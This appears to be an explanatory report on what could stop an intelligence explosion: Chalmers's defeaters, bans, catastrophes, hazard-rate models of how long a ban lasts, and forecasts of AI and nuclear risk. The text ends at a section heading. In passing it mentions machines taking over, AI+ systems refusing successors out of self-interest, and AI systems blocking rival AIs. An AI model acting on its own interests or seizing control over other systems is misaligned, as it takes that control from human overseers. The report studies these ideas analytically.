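# Situational defeaters of an intelligence explosion: catastrophe, resource limits and deliberate halts

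## What is an intelligence explosion, and what are its defeaters?

An intelligence explosion, which many writers call "the singularity", is a rapid rise to far-above-human intelligence in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. Whether it happens depends partly on whether AI systems can improve on themselves in this way, and partly on whether something stops them first. Philosophers use the term "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Examples include a nuclear war that wrecks the computer industry and a general loss of interest in building better AI.

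### Good's idea and Chalmers's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected the first such machine before 2000.

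Good's date was wrong, and he later changed his mind about the benefits too. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Good also thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, so he had given up on deliberate prevention as a possible defeater.

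Good's "unquestionably" leaves no room for interruptions. The philosopher David Chalmers made room for them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With these labels the argument runs, in slightly altered wording:

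1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time spans are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all three steps together, which is still roughly within centuries. Chalmers considered these spans conservative, since most advocates spoke of decades. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

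Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that brains are physical systems that people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that whatever method yields AI will probably allow improvement, as nearly all software does. The third premise is Good's reasoning, which Chalmers turns into a chain in which an AI+ designs a system more intelligent than itself by some fixed ratio, and each successor does the same. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

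In the detailed version of the third premise, each system will produce a better successor, again *absent defeaters*. A defeater could therefore stop the progression from AI+ to AI++ at any generation.

### Three kinds of obstacle

An intelligence explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, a link between that capacity and abilities people care about, and someone who uses the capacity. Chalmers names a different kind of obstacle to each.

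Structural obstacles mean that the self-amplifying capacity does not exist. Human intelligence might be close to the upper limit of what is possible, or humans might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. Each gain in intelligence might also lead to a smaller one. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and a 2.5 percent gain in the one after that. If that series continues forever, intelligence ends up only about 21 percent above where it began, even though nothing has interfered with the process.

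The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions lack support, partly because good ideas become harder to find as research proceeds. He cites American drug development, where a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. If AI research follows the same pattern and nothing offsets the decline, the third premise is false, and an explosion will not occur even without war or electricity shortages.

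Correlation obstacles arise when a capacity amplifies itself but other capacities improve little as a result. For example, programming skill might grow enormously without matching growth in the ability to do science or solve social problems.

Defeaters, or manifestation obstacles, are whatever keeps a capacity that exists and matters from being used. Chalmers was inclined to think these were the most serious obstacles. In a footnote, he supposes that whoever has the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favorable circumstances. He therefore divides defeaters into two kinds. A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to create more intelligent systems, or a contrary desire, while a situational defeater lies in outside circumstances.

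Chalmers's situational defeaters are disasters and resource limits. His examples of disasters include global war and a "gray goo" nanotechnology accident, in which tiny self-copying machines multiply out of control. On resources, he says that most feedback loops in nature eventually run short of something, such as energy, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. His motivational defeaters include cases where people lose the desire to build AI as the intelligence explosion approaches. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judge that successors would be against their own interests. He also classes "active prevention" as a motivational defeater, which causes some problems.

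### What the words "absent defeaters" do

The clause makes the conclusion conditional, so the argument claims only that AI++ will come if no defeater prevents it. If all three premises are true but a nuclear war destroys the laboratories, the chip factories and most of the people who know how to run them, AI++ will not appear, and the argument will still be correct. Someone can therefore be certain of every premise and still think an explosion improbable because they expect a war or an effective ban.

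The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of Chalmers's critics, suggested that humanity might destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity arrived. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers "perhaps so, perhaps not" and says he is content with the limited conclusion. He does not estimate how likely such an event is, so anyone who wants a forecast would need to make that estimate separately.

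The conclusion that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters" is trivially true if the qualifier just means "unless something prevents it". Philosophers of science discuss the same problem for laws that hold "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes the worry that such laws have no testable content as a major challenge to any theory of them.

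For Chalmers, a defeater must stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. He anticipates the objection that his conclusion is trivial, and concedes that it nearly would be if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity. Under his narrower definition, the conclusion could be false. Suppose AI+ systems want to build better successors, have ample computers and power, and face no war and no law against it, yet after two centuries they have never got far beyond the human level. This would be a counterexample, because no defeater is present.

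The time spans also make the claim easier to refute. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since measured human intelligence already rises on its own and would reach any level eventually. Chalmers replied that the known trend, about three IQ points per decade, yields 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but falls far short of AI++. The writer Luke Muehlhauser, who defends the same argument in his book draft *Ethics and Superintelligence*, allows 150 years for AI, two decades for each later step and two centuries for the whole. These tighter spans make the claim easier still to refute. Because the claim has deadlines, a catastrophe that delays AI++ past them counts as a defeater even if the explosion comes later. To prevent an explosion permanently, a defeater has to last or keep recurring.

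Chalmers himself notes that it can be unclear whether a resource limit stops systems from using a capacity or shows that they never had it. Suppose that AI+ systems stall because each further improvement requires more experiments than the world's computers can run. A defender of the argument will call this a shortage of computing power, and therefore a defeater, while a critic like Thorstad will call it diminishing returns, and therefore a false premise. Chalmers thinks the choice makes little difference for his purposes, and for a forecast that is right, because the explosion stops either way. But the choice does matter to the charge that the argument is empty. If defenders can blame every stall on resources, no stall could refute the argument, so they need independent evidence of a shortage, such as a demonstration that more computers would have restarted progress.

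### Why a ban counts as an outside circumstance

Active prevention is not classified consistently in the literature. In 2010 Chalmers listed it as a motivational defeater and gave "legal, financial, and military means" as examples. His later reply describes situational defeaters as catastrophes and resource limits, and motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successors, but does not mention prevention. Muehlhauser lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention under separate headings, which avoids classifying prevention as situational or motivational.

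Chalmers understandably classed prevention as a motivational defeater, since a ban expresses what a society wants. If humanity were a single agent able to build AI, a worldwide ban would be that agent's decision not to build it, and "motivational" would be the right word.

But the people who impose a ban are usually different from the people who must obey it. A company may have the money, staff and computers to train a more capable model, and intend to do so, in a country whose legislature has just made that a crime. The company is still motivated, but it lacks permission, and the police may already have taken its computers. For the company, the law is an external obstacle, much like a power cut. The same is true for an AI system that inspectors stop while it is designing its successor.

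Chalmers's own discussion supports this reading. He imagines a proponent who says that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome all motivational defeaters. That reply seems to work against disinclination, since one motivated builder can go ahead even if a million others have lost interest. It is much weaker against prevention because, as Chalmers notes, other AI+ systems may control the eager system and block it unless it comes first. Prevention can therefore stop even a fully motivated builder, which makes it hard to classify as a lack of motivation.

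In this report, prevention from outside the self-improving systems counts as a situational defeater, whether by law, treaty or sabotage. A halt that developers adopt for themselves is a borderline case. It looks like disinclination, because the company's leaders have changed their minds. But other people made the decision for the AI systems that would otherwise have built successors, and for any employees who wanted to continue, so the halt also counts as situational. Plain lack of interest remains motivational, as does a preference among AI systems themselves to have no successors.

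Disinclination has to be nearly universal to work, since one willing and able builder undoes it. Prevention can work however many builders are willing, but somebody has to find them and stop them for as long as the halt is to last.

### Three points of interruption

Chalmers notes that both motivational and situational defeaters could arise before AI exists, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

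A defeater that occurs before AI exists interrupts human work, which depends on researchers, factories and budgets. It does not refute the second and third premises, because both are conditional and their conditions are never met.

Between AI and AI+, machines can share the work, but Chalmers could not exclude the possibility that they would also cause a disaster. By then, people will also have seen human-level AI in operation, which may change what they are willing to permit.

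The path from AI+ to AI++ is a long chain of generations designed by systems more capable than any human. Chalmers expects these steps to go faster than the step from humans to AI+, because the designers run on much faster hardware. Outsiders who want to intervene may therefore have little time. But there is also a new source of prevention at this stage, since AI+ systems may be able to stop other AI+ systems.

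The relative length of the three stretches matters for disasters unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid impact. On Chalmers's loose time spans, the first stretch could take centuries and each of the others only decades. A disaster equally likely in every year would then most probably fall in the first stretch. Chalmers gave these spans in 2010, and as human-level AI gets closer, less of the first stretch remains in which such a disaster could happen.

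### Which defeaters did Chalmers expect?

Chalmers wrote that the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he added that it is far from obvious that there will be any. His motivational group includes both disinclination and active prevention, so a government ban is among the things he thought most likely to stop an explosion. He did not say which of the two was more likely, and he gave no probabilities for either. He doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not even try to prevent an explosion, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

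The computer scientist Marcus Hutter endorsed the ranking in a narrower form. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) says that, like Chalmers, he considers disinclination the "most (but not very) likely defeater", but he leaves out prevention, which Chalmers had grouped with it. Hutter judges prevention possible but politically very difficult. He compares it to the slow progress of talks on climate change, and thinks that stopping the development of faster computers would be even harder than stopping AI research. Muehlhauser disagrees about disinclination, which he considers unlikely to last given human curiosity and the power that AI would bring to its creators. He is no more hopeful about prevention, because humanity kept developing more powerful nuclear weapons even after seeing what they could do.

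## When does a defeater block an intelligence explosion for good?

Most wars, shortages and laws end eventually, so a defeater may block an intelligence explosion only temporarily. Depending on the defeater, the explosion may still happen within Chalmers's time spans, happen later, or never happen.

Suppose that human-level AI exists in 2030, and that two years later a war destroys most of the world's advanced chip factories. If countries rebuild quickly and AI+ arrives in 2055, the war has delayed AI+, but the second premise still holds because AI+ came within decades of AI. If rebuilding takes a century and AI+ arrives in 2140, the claim that AI+ comes "soon after" AI is false, but the claim that it comes "eventually" is still true. If the war leaves no survivors, both claims are false.

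The war is a defeater, so it is consistent with Chalmers's premise. It refutes only the plain forecast that drops the words "absent defeaters". Even then, a century's delay need not refute the forecast for the whole argument. Chalmers allows centuries for the path to AI++, so AI++ in 2170 would still fall within his timeframe, even if one step came much later than forecast.

Under Muehlhauser's tighter limit of two decades per step, AI+ in 2055 is five years late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a much faster pace, "a century in a decade", and a few years without chip factories would upset such a forecast. But faster forecasts do not add to the events that could permanently prevent an explosion.

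### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a general reason to expect AI+ to arrive in 2140, after a century's interruption, rather than never. He proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

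The conjecture is about where research ends up, whatever route it takes. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where you pour determines where the piles form first, but the box fills if you keep pouring. Researchers may still reach a capability that nobody prioritizes, either indirectly through some other technology or because general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

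Anders Sandberg gives two historical examples in *Differential Technology Development*. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before there were helicopters. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it existed by 1991. These cases fit the conjecture but are weak evidence for it, because ideas that nobody ever built are much less likely to become famous.

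If, as the rest of Chalmers's argument requires, AI able to produce better AI is both possible and important, then the conjecture implies that people will obtain it unless development effectively ceases. A temporary halt does not change this, because research resumes afterwards and the capability can still be discovered. A defeater therefore prevents an intelligence explosion permanently only if it lasts, or keeps recurring, for as long as an explosion would otherwise be possible (the persistence requirement).

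The derivation needs one more step, because Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Chalmers's assumption that people use a capacity unless some defeater stops them would supply that step. On that assumption, if a society knows how to build AI+ but forbids it, the ban is a defeater, and like any other defeater it must persist to block an intelligence explosion for good.

The conjecture's condition refers to science and technology in general. A world that outlaws advanced AI but continues with neuroscience, chip design and mathematics has not effectively ceased development, so the conjecture implies that the ban will eventually fail as AI becomes easier to build. If such a ban did last forever, it would be a counterexample. Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research continued. The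 persistence requirement is more modest than the conjecture because it only sets out what a permanent ban on AI alone would have to do, and leaves open whether such a ban is possible.

### Do societies give up technologies?

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* collects cases in which societies lost a technology or never used it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a primitive analog computer in the second century BC, and nobody made similarly complex machines again until at least the fourteenth century. Later builders could not reproduce Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

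Drago's examples work well against their target, Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and considers even the order of inventions more or less fixed. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, which allows any order and any delay, and which is about capabilities, while Drago's examples are particular devices. The capabilities those devices provided all came back or arrived from elsewhere. But the examples show that the delay can be long. A gap of fifteen centuries, like the one after the Greek computer, would exceed every deadline in Chalmers's argument.

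Drago objects that this defense is unfalsifiable. Whatever is missing today may appear tomorrow, and if it never appears, a defender can say that it wasn't important. The phrase "effectively cease" also allows defenders to say, if ten thousand years pass without AI+, that serious research must have stopped at some point. In an article for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a similar complaint about "absent defeaters", which he took to cover anything that may get in the way.

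Bostrom insists that the conjecture is not a tautology, and he is right if research effort is measured separately from its results, for instance by counting laboratories or budgets. If well-funded laboratories all over the world tried to build AI+ for ten thousand years and failed, that would count against the conjecture but would not refute it, because it has no deadline. Nobody can run such a test now, so the case for the conjecture rests on Bostrom's reasons and the historical record.

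The historical record mostly supports the view that possible technologies eventually get built. Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and concludes that none was completely effective. He also considers the objection that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and matter are limited, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He calls this uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could obtain any significant capability that it, or some small group within it, wanted. This reply applies well to AI, since many people want it.

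The more serious doubt concerns path dependence, meaning that early events can fix later ones. Sandberg says the conjecture in a sense denies long-run path dependence. If a fifty-year ban left behind a society with no further use for AI+, ending the ban would not bring the explosion back. But some lasting disinclination would then have replaced the ban, so a defeater would persist.

### The chance that a barrier never fails

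Let h(t) be the hazard rate at which a barrier fails, that is, the chance per year that it gives way at time t if it has held until then. Over a very short interval dt, the barrier holds with probability 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these probabilities for every interval from the start up to time t gives the chance that it is still standing:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx)

The same formula is standard in the study of human lifespans. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) explains that S(t) falls to zero only if the integral, called the cumulative hazard, grows without limit. If the integral stays finite, a positive share of cases never fails, which statisticians call the "cure fraction". For a ban on AI, the cure fraction is the chance that the ban lasts forever.

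A ban with a constant 5 percent chance of failing each year has about an 8 percent chance of surviving fifty years (0.95 to the 50th power) and a 0.6 percent chance of surviving a century. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the chance of lasting forever is exactly zero. David Eubanks (2008) makes this point in *Survival Strategies* about anything that people might want to preserve, from computer files to civilizations.

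If the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and halves every decade, perhaps because enforcement improves and the skills needed to build AI die out, its integral from zero to infinity is 0.05 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.72. The ban's chance of lasting forever is then exp(−0.72), or about 49 percent. Eubanks describes such cases by how many years at the initial hazard would carry the same total risk as the whole infinite future. Here the answer is a little over fourteen years.

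The hazard has to fall toward zero, and it has to fall fast enough. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of infinite quantities, gives the example of a series of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first 99 is 1 percent, and the chance of surviving them all is smaller than any ordinary positive number. A ban can behave the same way. Suppose its hazard starts at 0.05 and falls as 0.05/(1 + t/10), with t in years. Like the hazard that halves every decade, it reaches 0.025 after ten years, but it declines more slowly from then on.

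| Chance that the ban still holds | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5 percent a year | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 0.05, halves every decade | 70% | 50% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Starts at 0.05, falls as 0.05/(1 + t/10) | 71% | 41% | 30% | 10% | 0 |

After ten years, the two declining hazards are almost impossible to tell apart, even though the ban has a 50% chance of being permanent under one and no chance under the other. A ban's success in its first decade is therefore poor evidence that it will last forever.

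A ban's survival so far is some evidence that it will last longer. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough to make things that have lasted longer likely to last longer still. If a ban is equally likely to have a 5 percent or a 0.1 percent yearly risk of failing, and it survives fifty years, the probability that it has the lower risk rises above 90 percent. But even at the lower risk, the ban has an even chance of failing within about 700 years, and its probability of failing approaches 1 over time. So anyone who gives permanent prevention a probability of 10 percent must think it at least 10 percent likely that the cumulative hazard is finite.

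To block an intelligence explosion for good, a defeater has to last only as long as an explosion would otherwise be possible. Sandberg notes that intelligent life probably has only a finite amount of time in the universe, but in practice this limit relaxes the requirement very little. For a barrier to have an even chance of lasting just 10,000 years, its average chance of failing each year must be no more than about 1 in 14,000.

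### What could last long enough?

Extinction is the simplest case of a permanent block because, as Bostrom puts it, "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct". But a disaster that killed every human would not stop an explosion if it left behind AI systems able to run factories and design successors.

A loss of industrial capacity would also block an intelligence explosion for good if the survivors could never again make advanced computers. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but never recover from. A slow recovery would only delay an intelligence explosion.

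Unlike a law, a physical limit cannot lapse. To prevent an explosion, it would have to stop progress short of AI++ on every route, including brain emulation and the enhancement of human brains. Bostrom sees no fundamental obstacle in physics to the technologies that would transform the human condition, including machine intelligence. He also points out that difficulty alone is a weak barrier, since a path of many hard but feasible steps is a reason to expect a long wait. A limit that made AI++ impossible outright would falsify the third premise, so only a shortage of something like energy or materials would count as a defeater.

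The last candidate is a prohibition that sustains itself. Bostrom says relinquishment would have to be "global and permanent", with no country or underground movement able to continue the research, for tens of thousands of years and beyond. In a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, he describes a world order that might sustain such a ban, which he calls a singleton. It has only one independent agent at the highest level, so no outside competitor can overtake it, and surveillance might protect it from revolt. The hazard could then keep falling as the regime grew more secure.

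Several layers of enforcement could lower the hazard further, but only if they do not all fail together. Eubanks illustrates this with data storage. Suppose each copy of a file has an even chance of failing in a given year, and every year you replace the failed copies and add one more. The file then has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. If there is also any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the copies at once, the file's chance of lasting forever drops to zero. If a ban is enforced by inspectors, export controls and national police, a world war or a revolution could make all three fail at once.

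### How temporary defeaters can have permanent effects

Several defeaters in succession can satisfy the persistence requirement together. A war might be followed by a ban, the ban by a long depression, and the depression by another war. Such a succession blocks an explosion if no gap between defeaters is long enough for one to happen. Faster explosions require shorter gaps, so a succession that could stop a fifty-year explosion may not stop a two-year one.

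Bostrom examines the special case in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. In every cycle there is some chance that people break through to a much higher level of technology or die out. Unless that chance shrinks to zero quickly enough, the pattern will end with probability one. For example, if each recovery has a 10 percent chance of producing an explosion before the next collapse, the chance that twenty recoveries pass without one is about 12 percent. Bostrom concludes that endless repetition would need a carefully calibrated mechanism that brings down every advanced civilization but never kills everyone. A series of accidents seems unlikely to do that.

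A temporary defeater may also last long enough for a permanent one to arrive. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the survival formula to civilization. They show that if technology stagnates at a level where the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is above zero, such a catastrophe is eventually certain. If a halt froze all technology, catastrophe could therefore come before development resumed. If catastrophe and resumption each have a constant rate, the chance that catastrophe comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

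Natural extinction is very unlikely to come before a ban fails. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural extinction rate is below 1 in 870,000 per year, so if a ban has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, extinction would come first less than once in 43,000 times. If nuclear and biological weapons raised the extinction rate to 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, extinction would come first about 2 percent of the time. The ban, which has no chance of lasting forever by itself, would then have about a 2 percent chance of helping to prevent an intelligence explosion permanently.

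Delays matter even when an explosion follows, because they can change who builds AI and how. Sandberg grants for the sake of argument that every technology will be found eventually, but stresses that the order of discovery can still affect how dangerous the world becomes. He suggests that the New World could have escaped its massive pandemics if vaccines had existed before long sea voyages began. Similarly, a ten-year halt in one country might let another take the lead, or give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems before they have to.

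Machine learning is now so far ahead of brain emulation that a pause of a few years would hardly alter which comes first, but a century's interruption might. That could affect the AI's values. Chalmers expects AI based on emulated human brains to inherit roughly human values, including human flaws, whereas the values of other kinds of AI depend on how people design them.

Chalmers points out that earlier AI+ systems may be able to block a later one that is eager to build successors, so which AI+ comes first could decide whether there is an explosion at all. If a defeater caused a delay of a few years that changed which system came first, it could permanently prevent an explosion, even after the defeater itself had gone.

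## How likely is a catastrophe to come before transformative AI?

A catastrophe can prevent transformative AI only if it happens first, so a forecaster needs to know how soon AI will arrive as well as how likely the catastrophe is. A nuclear war in 2080, for example, would be too late to prevent AI systems built in 2030.

Suppose that catastrophe has a constant hazard rate c and the arrival of AI has a constant rate a. As with a catastrophe that might strike before a halt ends, its chance of coming first is its rate divided by the sum of the two. The survival formula shows why. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is exp(−(c + a)t), and multiplying this by c dt and adding up over all times gives:

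P(catastrophe first) = ∫₀^∞ c·exp(−(c + a)t) dt = c/(c + a)

If catastrophes occur at a rate of 1 percent a year and transformative AI arrives at a rate of 20 percent a year, the probability that catastrophe comes first is 0.01/0.21, or about 5 percent. If AI's rate is 2 percent, the probability is 0.01/0.03, or about 33 percent. The yearly risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, but there is much more time for one to happen when AI takes longer to arrive.

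The 33 percent chance that catastrophe comes first builds up over decades. After 24 years at those rates, there is a 17 percent chance that catastrophe has come first, 34 percent that AI has, and 49 percent that neither has happened.

### How soon might AI arrive?

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ enough to cover both cases. A good source for late dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The survey questions were about "AGI", defined as commercial AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is close to Chalmers's human-level AI, and it could exist some years before AI had transformed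 the economy.

The median expert thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by 80 percent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The implied hazard rate stays between about 1.7 and 2.7 percent a year, so a constant 2 percent fits this forecast fairly well.

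The early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The update came out on November 10, 2026, less than fourteen months before 2028, so the implied rate is about 40 to 90 percent a year. A rate of 20 percent is slow by comparison. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

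Neither forecast is very stable. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. Opinions that changed this much in three months could change back. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model while the survey was still open. This is a reason to expect transformative AI well before 2050, though it does not show that 2027 is right.

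### Nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, while a sample of the American public said 10 percent. Spread evenly over the twenty years, the experts' estimate is about 0.25 percent a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05 percent.

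The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used a much higher threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, who made forecasts, debated them in teams and then revised them. One question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 percent of humanity, now over 800 million people, within a five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 4 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year, and the 13 nuclear experts' median was 8 percent, or about 0.11 percent a year.

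The superforecasters in the two studies thus gave nearly the same yearly rate to events whose minimum death tolls differ eightyfold. Both medians can be right only if the danger fell between 2022 and 2024, or if almost any nuclear war that kills 10 million people would kill hundreds of millions. A simpler explanation is that nobody can estimate rates this small to within a factor of two or three.

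History only weakly constrains estimates of nuclear risk. No nuclear war has killed 10 million people in the 81 years since 1945. Some tournament forecasters applied the "rule of three" to this kind of record. Under that rule, if something has not happened in n years, a yearly rate above 3/n is unlikely. For 81 years, that makes only rates above about 3.7 percent unlikely. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, which Williams and colleagues convert to 2.2 percent a year. No attack followed, but at that rate there was still a 63 percent chance of getting through the 21 years to 2026 without one.

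The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows how much disagreement a median can hide. In three workshops, 36 experts and forecasters considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear strike on an American state. For one of the China crises, their estimates for that last stage differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated once a second, one participant's figures would imply an all-out war after eleven seconds on average, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

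Part of this comes from multiplying the chances of successive steps. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance ends up at 1 in 100,000, and one who gives each step 1 percent ends up at 1 in 10 billion. Expertise made no difference to the answers. These are chances of escalation once a crisis has begun, so they do not give c directly, but they are a reason for caution about using a median. If five equally credible forecasters say 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 percent, their median is 1 percent and their average is about 8 percent. Anyone who takes the most worried experts seriously should use a higher c than the published medians imply.

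Expectations also swing from year to year. For *Welcome to 2036*, a report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists what they expected within ten years. Twenty-two percent expected someone to use a nuclear weapon, down from 48 percent a year earlier, yet more than 40 percent expected a world war. Fifty-eight percent expected AI that matches humans at any task. These figures are shares of respondents and don't measure how probable each person thought the event was. Still, the one-year drop in the nuclear figure suggests that news about current wars strongly affects people's views of the next decade.

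### Pandemics and natural disasters

Bridget Williams, who also led the nuclear study, and the institute reported the tournament's results on disease. Most teams started from history, using it to put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.1 to 0.5 percent, most often around 0.3 percent. Several teams noted that this would mean a 20 to 24 percent chance by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck populations that had never been exposed to a disease common elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that few such populations remain.

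The superforecasters gave a natural pathogen a 1 percent chance of killing at least 10 percent of humanity by 2100, and an engineered one a 0.8 percent chance. Together these come to a little over 0.02 percent a year, less than half their rate for nuclear war.

Experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about engineered pathogens. The gap was widest for extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The biological-risk experts put the chance of engineered pathogens causing extinction by 2100 at 1.01 percent, about 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012 percent. But only seven of these experts completed the final survey, and the organizers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk. Williams warns against treating these experts as representative of the field.

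The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. Past performance therefore gives no reason to prefer either group, and accuracy over three years may in any case be poor evidence of accuracy over the next seventy-five.

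Supervolcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and other disasters that people do not cause add little to the total risk. The superforecasters gave them a 0.05 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 1 in 160,000 a year. Even if transformative AI has only a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that such a disaster comes first is about 1 in 3,000. The superforecasters put the risk from all causes combined, including AI itself, at about 9 percent by 2100, or 0.12 percent a year.

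### Which comes first?

The table combines three catastrophe rates with four rates for AI. The catastrophe rate in the 1 percent row is four times the nuclear experts' rate, and would suit someone who thinks the published medians are much too low.

| Yearly rate of catastrophe | AI at 2% a year | AI at 20% | AI at 40% | AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (superforecasters, 10 million nuclear deaths) | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
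| 0.25% (experts, same event) | 11% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% (illustration) | 33% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

The probability that a catastrophe comes before transformative AI depends about as much on when AI arrives as on the risk of nuclear war. A fivefold disagreement about the risk of war, such as one between an expert and a superforecaster, changes that probability by about the same factor. So does a disagreement over whether the annual chance of transformative AI is 2 percent or 10 percent.

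Someone unsure when transformative AI will arrive should calculate the chance that a catastrophe comes first under each possible AI rate, then average those chances. Suppose you accept the nuclear experts' 0.25 percent and think AI rates of 2 and 20 percent are equally likely. The chances are then about 11 and 1.2 percent, which average to about 6 percent. Averaging the AI rates first, to 11 percent, would yield only 2.2 percent, because it gives too little weight to the possibility of a long wait for AI.

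### Why most of these catastrophes would not be defeaters

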